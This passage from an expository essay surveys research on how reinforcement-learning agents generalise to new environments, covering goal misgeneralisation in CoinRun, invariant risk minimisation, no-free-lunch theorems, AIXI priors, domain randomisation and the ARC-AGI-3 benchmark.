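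In the second example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters to feed them. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it will do worse in new zoos than a robot that looks through the windows. More practice in the same zoos won't correct this, because the maps keep working there.

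In every zoo, including the new ones, a robot that can read the local map does better to use it than to look through the windows. Looking through the windows is better only if the robot is unsure how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for new environments may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent still considers possible.

They state the problem formally as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state and has to infer the rest. Let *D* be the evidence from the training environments, *M* one complete description of how all the environments in the family behave, and P(*M* | *D*) the probability of that description given the evidence. In the guessing game, each *M* is a rule for labelling every possible image, and many such rules agree on the training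 images but differ on new ones.

Ghosh and colleagues then define what they call the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. At the start of each episode, chance selects one M according to P(M | *D*), and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, *s*), where *s* is the ordinary state, such as the image. The agent observes *s* but not M. If the probabilities assigned before training were well chosen, a policy's average return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return in the real test:

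J(π, epistemic POMDP) = E[ J(π, M) | *D* ]

The policy that does best in the partly hidden problem is therefore the one to use in new environments, even though each real environment is fully visible. Because every failed attempt is evidence about M, this policy usually needs memory. Memory was also rewarded in Biedenkapp's two-context example, where the agent could not see the context. Here the agent can see the context but has not learned what it implies.

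Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the agent's behaviour is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is at that moment. For example, a robot should drive straight to the shelf in a familiar type of warehouse and look around more in an unfamiliar one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods that ignore the agent's uncertainty can fail badly.

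Nobody can compute P(M | *D*) for a game played from images, so Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, uses a rough approximation. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections from the training levels, and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. They tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in Bigfish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, the standard agent's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained network's, a decline that LEEP avoided.

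Training in more environments also reduces the uncertainty. With enough training zoos, the robot would read nearly every new map correctly, so following the map would again be the right choice.

### A coin that never moved

In every standard CoinRun level, the coin lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that heads for the coin makes the same moves as one that runs to the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

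Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. For example, a robot whose capabilities fail in a new warehouse may stop in an aisle, while one with a misgeneralised goal delivers the parcel to the wrong shelf, quickly and without collisions. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage.

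An ordinary test score can hide the problem, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes this small difference to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than to any tendency to seek out the coin.

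To check what the agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. Their training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The part of the system that chose actions had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to give high estimates next to the wall, although the researchers had not rewarded moving right or being next to the wall.

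A feature can mislead an agent even if it matches the reward imperfectly in training. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

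### Why more levels from the same generator cannot help

Take two policies, one that heads for the coin and one that runs right. In every level *c* that the standard generator can produce, both lead to the same result:

R(π_coin, *c*) = R(π_right, *c*)

Their averages are then equal over the whole distribution *p* and over any number of levels drawn from it, so no amount of data from *p* favours one over the other. Both will pass a held-out test from the same generator, and a PAC-Bayes bound can give both the same guarantee. The guarantee is correct, because an agent that runs right will get the coin in nearly all new levels from that generator. It goes wrong only in levels that have zero probability under *p*.

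If the generator occasionally moved the coin, training on more levels would eventually help. Langosco and colleagues found that when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably than when none did, and larger shares helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, only those 2,000 provide information about whether the coin or the end of the level matters.

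A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the variation doesn't have to cover all the positions the agent will meet later. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for it elsewhere. In mazes, the variation had to be wider. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, then let its position vary within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. No single share of varied environments is enough for every task.

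### How many environments rule out a misleading feature

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates exactly how many training environments are needed in a simplified problem. The learner makes predictions instead of taking actions, and it has unlimited labelled examples from each environment, so only the number of environments is limited.

For a small case, suppose the robot must predict whether an aisle is blocked (*y* = +1) or clear (*y* = −1). It has three measurements, each equal to a fixed strength times *y* plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The first is a depth reading, whose strength is 1 in every warehouse. The other two are the brightness of the aisle lamp and the level of background noise. They also vary with blockages, but to a degree that depends on local habits:

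| Warehouse | Strength of brightness | Strength of noise level | Strength of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers had proposed invariant risk minimisation to filter out such local features. It searches for a summary of the measurements for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. Suppose the company trains only in warehouses A and B. Brightness fails this test because it should get more weight in A than in B, and the noise level fails because it should get more weight in B. But their sum has the same strength in both warehouses and should get the same weight, so it passes.

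Using the sum along with the depth reading also improves predictions in warehouses A and B, from 84% correct to about 96%. In a customer's warehouse where both local relationships are reversed, with strengths of −1.5 and −0.5, the combined rule is right only about 28% of the time, while the depth reading alone is still right 84% of the time, as it is in every warehouse.

Adding warehouse C to the training set exposes the sum, because its strength there is only 1. Nor does any other mixture of the two features survive. A mixture with weights *a* and *b* would need the same strength in all three warehouses, so that

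1.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5*a* + 1.5*b* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*

and this is possible only if *a* and *b* are both zero. The depth reading is then all that remains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version for measurements that are linear functions of the underlying features. Under mild conditions, the method is sure to ignore *d* misleading features if there are more than *d* training environments. If there are *d* or fewer, and they differ enough from one another, the rule with the lowest training error always uses some of the misleading features. If a camera image contains 1,000 features that vary with local habits, the company would need at least 1,001 warehouses.

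The relationships also have to differ between these warehouses. Ten copies of warehouse A would rule out no more than one copy would. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not study agents, but by the same reasoning, 100,000 standard CoinRun levels amount to a single environment with respect to the coin's position.

Their result for non-linear problems, which are closer to the problems neural networks are used for, is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only the reliable features on inputs like those in the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. This predictor is almost perfect by the method's own criterion. But in an environment that differs enough from the training ones, nearly all inputs are unlike the training inputs, so the predictor behaves as if it had been trained without the method. If the local relationships reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong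 about 97.5% of the time.

This proves that such a predictor can satisfy the criterion, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues do identify one protection, a set of training environments that roughly covers the range of future ones, but ordinary training would do just as well with such a set.

### Which of the fitting policies training produces

When several policies do equally well in the training environments, the outcome depends on the learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

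Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices much more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze that was new in every episode. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from four colours and six shapes, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

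The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in the training had required them to have consistent preferences between objects. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

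Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with their gem, so which feature an agent prefers probably depends on the details of the set-up. The order of the two training stages could also change what an agent finally pursued. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

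Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It represents an agent by a few numbers that measure how much the agent values different features, and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The predictions were accurate, even for kinds of training history that they had not used to fit the model. If this carried over to larger systems, developers could sometimes anticipate which misleading feature an agent will follow and add environments that expose it. So far the evidence comes from small mazes with coloured shapes, which Brown and Young describe as a deliberately controlled toy setting.

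### Training that searches for revealing levels

Another approach is to change how training selects its levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal there perfectly and still do badly at the right one. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is distinguishing, because a mouse that goes to the corner misses it.

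Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which rare levels hardly affect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, only 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well stop with that policy. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and the mistake lowers the reward by 0.8 in each, the mouse loses 0.72 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this failure can happen whenever the share of distinguishing training levels is no larger than the margin at which training stops. It doesn't have to happen, and in CoinRun a share of 2% was enough to avoid most of it.

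Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how much less the policy earns in a level than the best policy for that level would. During training, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so those mazes become common in training until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

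An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to 0.02, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 under every distribution over the available levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

In small grid-world experiments, agents that trained on randomly selected levels pursued the wrong goal. Agents that trained with an adversary did so less often, and the more advanced adversarial methods did best, although none found the ideal policy in every case. The improvement applies to features that vary too rarely in training. Researchers originally promoted these methods as a way to make learning more efficient and capabilities more robust.

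Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels and that the agent can train in these levels once the adversary has found them. They don't assume that anyone knows in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. They concede that a different approach may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. For example, the standard CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so an adversary could search every seed without finding a level where the coin is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator to move the coin.

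## Where the distribution over environments comes from

Every guarantee so far holds relative to *p*, and somebody chose *p*. The CoinRun programmers put the coin at the right-hand end, and the programmers of the simulated warehouses gave every floor good grip. Drawing more environments from *p* can't correct such a choice. A neutral distribution would help, one that a company could adopt without knowing anything about its future customers. Under the obvious candidate, which makes every possibility equally likely, a robot's training provides no information about the environments it hasn't seen.

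### When every possibility is equally likely

Suppose there are only five warehouses, and in each of them the parcels belong behind either the left door or the right door. A robot trains in the first three and finds that the left door is correct every time. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign doors to the five warehouses, and four of them agree with what the robot has seen. Compare a robot that always takes the left door with one that takes the left door in the training warehouses and the right door everywhere else:

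| Correct doors in warehouses 4 and 5 | Deliveries by the robot that always goes left | Deliveries by the robot that switches to the right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 0 |
| left, right | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 1 |
| right, right | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both robots succeeded in all three training warehouses, and both get one of the two remaining warehouses right on average. A robot that tosses a coin at every door also averages one out of two, as does a robot that failed in all three training warehouses.

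This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a general version by counting. If there are *n* situations with *k* possible answers each, and the learner has seen the answers to *m* of them, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) complete sets of answers fit the observations. For any unseen situation, each possible answer appears in *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these sets, or 1/*k* of them. This is true however the learner uses its data, so no algorithm can beat chance on average across these sets.

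This is consistent with the guarantee that a robot with no failures in 1,000 fresh warehouses has a failure rate of at most 0.3%. If there are very many warehouses, any given robot fails in about half of them under nearly every assignment of doors. It would almost certainly fail the test, so the test would hardly ever certify it wrongly. Someone who considered all assignments equally likely would have to attribute a perfect record to luck, and would still expect the robot to fail in half of the warehouses it had not visited.

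Statistical theory also leaves open which policies a designer should favour at the outset. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic starts again at 0 after 18. A learner must find an unknown function *f* and has seen that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. Most people would guess *f*(*x*) = *x*, which predicts *f*(0) = 0. But the function

*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

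fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it predicts *f*(0) = 9. The usual defence of the simpler guess is that it belongs to a small set of candidates, the 361 straight-line functions, so a good fit is less likely to be an accident. The other function also belongs to a set of 361, made up of all functions that begin with *x*³ − 4*x*². The theory protects against overfitting equally well in both sets, but it can't tell the learner which of them contains a good approximation to the truth. PAC-Bayes theory likewise leaves the choice of prior to the designers.

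A company can't determine the distribution over environments just by looking at the buildings of all its past customers. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies again, with each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unseen case. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Every creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. After inputs of 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have functions that are correct on those three. But if the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new input on the fourth day, which is the rate expected by chance. Selection can improve the survival rate on new inputs only if the original population was already weighted towards suitable functions.

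### The reply that the world has structure

The standard reply is that the uniform average doesn't describe the real world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under a uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quantified this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs some data. A very short program can output a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Strings with appreciable structure are extremely rare. At most about one in 500,000 strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A uniform average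 is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most compressed far more than random labels would. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks still found enough structure to guarantee most of their performance on new cases. Language models, including some untrained ones, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions than to complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, which would explain why one type of network can learn so many different things.

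This is good evidence against the uniform average, but it leaves a huge range of other distributions possible. Simplicity also doesn't make up for a badly chosen training set, as another example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. The inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If the training strings were picked by coin toss, the same learner would very likely find the right rule. The true rule is equally simple in both cases, and only the choice of training strings differs. A warehouse generator that gives every floor good grip produces a training set with the same flaw.

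*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws a more modest conclusion from the theorems. A standard learning algorithm needs both data and a model, which is a bias about what the answer may look like. The reasonable demand is that the algorithm do as well as possible relative to that model. On this view, the company can justify its training method in general terms but must justify its choice of warehouses separately.

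### A prior over all computable environments

The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing is to include every environment that a computer could simulate and to weight each by its simplicity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed this as a definition of machine intelligence. The number of such environments is infinite, so a uniform distribution over them is impossible, and some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter halve the weight of an environment for each additional bit in its shortest description:

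Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, works out the consequences of every action under this weighting and picks the best. AIXI is purely theoretical, because no program can compute K for every environment.

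The length of a description depends on the language, which in this theory means a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter "simply pick one universal Turing machine" and fix it. They justify this on the grounds that any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. Changing the machine therefore changes the complexity of any environment by at most the length of that program.

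This argument is strong for prediction. Suppose a predictor combines many candidate models and gives the best of them an initial weight of *w*. Its total loss, in bits, exceeds that model's by at most log₂(1/*w*). For a weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about ten bits, however many predictions it makes. A poor choice of machine therefore increases the loss early on, but its effect fades as the predictor sees more data.

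An agent may never see the data that would correct its beliefs, because its actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that AIXI's behaviour depends drastically on the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. For example, a delivery robot might always take the slow outer aisle and earn 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a shortcut would earn 0.9. Its prior puts 99% of the probability on the hypothesis that everything is normal while it keeps to the outer aisle, but that any departure brings zero reward forever. The remaining 1% goes to the ordinary universal mixture. The shortcut's expected reward is then at most 0.01, so the robot stays in the outer aisle. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations there, so the 99% never changes.

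Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It is still universal in the technical sense, because it gives every computable environment some probability. The machine that produces it is fairly close to the original, since it can run any of the original's programs with about seven extra bits. They prove that a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy that earns more than some small threshold. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured with another, and under some choices of machine "do nothing" can score close to the highest.

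These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs look unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal requires a short translation program from some trusted machine, but somebody still has to choose that machine. An earlier attempt was to average over all machines, weighted by how easily they imitate each other, but no stable average exists. Extra exploration would eventually correct the robot's dogma, but in an environment with real traps it could also destroy the robot. Angshul Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that claims of general intelligence have no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks and their distribution.

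Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolutely neutral prior exists and propose a relative one. They give the reference machine access to everything the designers already know, such as stored data, software and the contents of the web, and then favour programs that are short given that knowledge. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data which the designers lacked. No short program can create such information, so this prior is the best that anyone in the designers' position could hope for. The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't solve the problem of the robot in the outer aisle, and the ideal predictor is again impossible to compute. But it clarifies the limits of a company's warehouse generator, since even a million generated floor plans together contain no more information about customers'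 buildings than the programmers put in.

### Generated levels and levels that people designed

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, measured what a generator can miss. They took four arcade games, each with five human-designed levels, and for each game wrote a generator that produced new levels from the main components of the existing ones. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the difficulty. At high difficulty a generator could produce up to about 10²⁴ different levels, and the agents got a new one in every episode, so they could not succeed by memorising levels.

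Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. For others, the difficulty began at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. Justesen and colleagues then tested the agents on 30 new generated levels at the highest difficulty and on the five human-designed levels. As a share of the maximum possible score, the results for the training method that did better on the hard generated levels were:

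| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

In Solarfox, the agent steers a ship that never stops moving and collects gems while dodging fireballs. Its skill carried over almost completely from generated levels to human-designed ones, although this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the agent must cross roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen, it won 57% of the hard generated levels but no games on the human-designed levels. Testing on held-out levels from the Frogs generator would not have revealed this failure.

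One of the five failures on human-designed Frogs levels has an obvious cause. That level has a river on the row where the agent starts, and the generator never put one there. Justesen and colleagues compared the layouts of 1,000 generated levels per game with the human-designed ones and found that the other four Frogs levels lay close to a small group of generated levels. They could not say exactly why the agents failed on those four too. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from anything the generator produced, yet the agents kept about half of their relative score. Similarity of layout was a poor guide to whether a skill would transfer, so comparing floor plans may be a poor way for a company to check its simulator.

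Zelda allows a more direct comparison, because some agents trained on four of the human-designed levels and were tested on the fifth. They scored 1.91 out of a possible 8, while the best agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels scored 0.96. Both scores are poor, and a single test level proves little, but training on four levels from the same source as the test level helped more here than training on unlimited levels from a slightly different source.

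Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks which rely purely on procedural generation are a poor way to make progress on generalisation. In such a benchmark the context is just a seed. Changing the seed from 17 to 18 produces a different level, but researchers can't control how it differs. They can only test the agent on new seeds from the same distribution, so they can't test whether it copes with narrower aisles than it trained on, or with a new combination of familiar features. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine procedural generation with parameters that researchers can set directly. For the delivery company, this would mean a separate control for floor friction, so the programmers would at least see that they had left it at a single value.

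### Domain randomisation

Robot builders have long used such controls to cope with what they don't know about reality. The method is called domain randomisation, and for the delivery robot it works as follows:

1. The engineers list the properties of real buildings that they can't measure in advance, such as floor friction, parcel weight, lighting and the delay between a command and the motor's response.
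2. They choose a range for each property, wide enough that they expect the real value to lie inside it.
3. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value for each property from its range.
4. The robot completes a shift under those values without being told what they are, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return over all the draws.
5. The engineers install the finished policy in a real building with no further training.

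Researchers randomise the simulation in the hope that the real world will be one more variation. By 2018, according to Justesen and colleagues, other researchers had used random textures to train a policy that flew indoors in the real world, and random objects to train a robot arm that could grasp things in realistic settings.

Engineers make every choice in the first three steps, which define the environment distribution. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Robust* that the draws mostly follow a uniform distribution by default, although some methods give more weight to the variations that the policy handles worst. A uniform distribution needs a fixed range, and even then it isn't neutral. Suppose the engineers know only that the friction coefficient lies between 0.1 and 1. A robot that brakes from 2 metres per second then needs between about 0.2 and 2 metres to stop. If they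 draw the friction coefficient uniformly, the robot needs more than a metre in about 12% of training episodes. If they draw the stopping distance uniformly, it needs more than a metre in about 57%. The engineers could say in either case that they had assumed nothing about the floor, but the robot would get very different amounts of practice on slippery floors.

Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked why domain randomisation works as well as it does. They model the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each setting of the unknown physical parameters. They define the gap between simulation and reality as the difference in real-world reward between a policy trained with domain randomisation and the best policy for the real world. They prove that under mild conditions this gap can be small without any real-world training.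 Memory is also important in their theory.

The proof relates the gap to the cost of learning on the job, and a simple case shows the connection. Suppose there are ten possible levels of friction, all equally likely in training. A robot with memory could brake a few times at the start of each shift, work out the friction and then drive accordingly. Suppose this would cost it at most 2 points per shift, at any level of friction, compared with a robot that knew the friction from the beginning. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average, so if it succeeds, its policy also loses at most 2 points on average over the ten levels. It can't lose less than nothing at any level. In the worst case, then, the whole loss falls on the one level that the customer happens to have, and the robot loses 20 points there. In general, if *L* is the cost of learning and *w* is the probability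 that training gave to the real conditions,

gap ≤ *L*/*w*

The bound is more useful for longer shifts. The return lost to a few test stops stays about the same while the total return grows, so the gap becomes a smaller share of the total.

The engineers' choices determine the probability *w*. Widening the ranges protects against more possibilities but makes each of them rarer in training, and the bound grows in proportion to 1/*w*, much faster than the logarithm that applies to pure prediction. If the simulator cannot produce the real level of friction, or if the building has a ramp and the simulator has no parameter for slopes, *w* is zero and there is no bound. The argument also requires that the robot can learn without losing much return. For example, it can learn how slippery the floor is from a few hard stops and then carry on. If one mistaken test could end the shift for good, as in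 Leike and Hutter's dogmatic example, *L* would be as large as the whole return.

### Checking a simulator against real trials

The direct way to test whether *p* is close enough to *q* is to run the same policies in environments drawn from each. Majumdar and colleagues did this with a single policy when they flew their drone. Comparing several policies also shows whether the simulator ranks them correctly. The usual measure is the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

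Simulator scores can correlate strongly with real scores and still be far from them. If four versions of the robot score 90, 80, 70 and 60 in the simulator and 50, 40, 30 and 20 in real buildings, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every simulator score is 40 points too high. The company can safely use the simulator to choose the best version, but it would have to subtract those 40 points before promising a customer a score, and the difference may not be the same in other buildings.

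The sample size for a correlation is the number of policies, however many trials each one gets. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 measured on five policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.99. With twenty policies, the interval is about 0.76 to 0.96. The policies also need to differ in ways that matter to customers. An error in the simulator's friction won't show up in the comparison if every policy brakes in the same way, or if all the real trials take place on dry floors.

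The Zelda results of Justesen and colleagues allow a small check of this kind, with human-designed levels standing in for reality. Their paper reports five sets of agents trained on generated levels, which differ in the method or length of training. The correlation between the sets' average scores on hard generated levels and on human-designed levels is about 0.56, but five cases are too few to estimate it reliably. When training at the highest fixed difficulty continued from 60 to 100 million steps, the agents' average score rose from 3.56 to 4.38 on the generated levels and fell from 1.50 to 1.39 on the human-designed ones. The decline is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the extra training helped on the human-designed levels.

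## Whether very broad training makes up for a limited set of environments

The delivery company trained its robot in one kind of building, whereas developers of large language models rely on breadth. They first train a neural network to predict text, and often images, from a large part of the internet. They then train it on many kinds of task, such as writing software, solving mathematical problems and operating other programs. They don't draw these tasks from a distribution that describes future users' problems. They hope that almost any new problem will be close to something in the model's training, or that the model will be able to solve it anyway.

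Recent results support the idea that very broad training can make up for a limited set of environments. The small networks that played CoinRun and Frogs had each learned one game from scratch, and they failed when the coin was moved or the layout changed. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, completed a set of unpublished games designed to be unlike existing ones. It usually needed fewer moves than a typical human player.

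### Wide coverage and learning within the episode

One explanation for such success is wide coverage, since a new environment is often a new mixture of familiar parts. Suppose each game combines ten mechanics, such as gravity, keys or mirrors, and an agent can complete a game only if it has learned all ten in training. If training covered 90% of the mechanics that designers use, and each game's ten are chosen independently, the agent completes about 35% of new games. With 99% coverage, it completes about 90%. Modestly wider training can therefore sharply raise test scores, although the agent still fails any game that includes even one mechanic missing from its training.

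The other explanation is that the model learns the rules during the episode, like the robot that skids once and then brakes earlier for the rest of its shift. If eight rules are possible and each well-chosen test move eliminates half of those left, three moves identify the right one. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that breadth teaches this skill too, because an agent has to practise updating its beliefs when it keeps meeting new sets of rules, but not when it only gets more tasks in a single fixed world.

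Learning within the episode still depends partly on coverage. Three test moves are enough only if the true rule is among the model's eight candidates, and its training largely determines what those candidates are. The paper also defines its objective as average performance over a distribution of environments, which is J(π, *p*) again. Adding environments widens *p* but doesn't guarantee that future ones will come from it. The two explanations still make different predictions. An agent that relies mainly on coverage should do better in environments that resemble its training, while one that relies mainly on learning within the episode should do much worse without its memory.

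### Games made to be unfamiliar

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a benchmark for learning in unfamiliar environments. Each environment is a turn-based game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. Its designers assume only what they regard as basic human knowledge, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differ, they ask whether one program that solves both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 100 lines but 100 lines can also solve both, the games are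 probably too alike. Except on the easy opening level, a player moving at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public then tried each candidate game without instructions, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them completed every level. It assembled 135 games from 414 candidates and published 25 as a demonstration. Another 55 form the semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models through their providers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition, and very few partners have access to them. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

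This separation is a response to the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, which consisted of static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results, millions of times over. Every hidden test puzzle then closely resembles something in the training data, even if nobody has leaked it. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think labelled green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. The puzzles use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

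The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level it is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is the number made by the median tester who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as this tester gets 25%, and the foundation stops it at five times as many. A model that beats the tester gets slightly more than full marks. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15. A model that matches the median tester on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

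Very low scores are hard to interpret under this formula. A model that completed only the first level of every game, in three times as many moves as the tester, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%. The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the original top score as 0.37%, when models were still compared with the second-best of the ten testers. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of ten people completed each game, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

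### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

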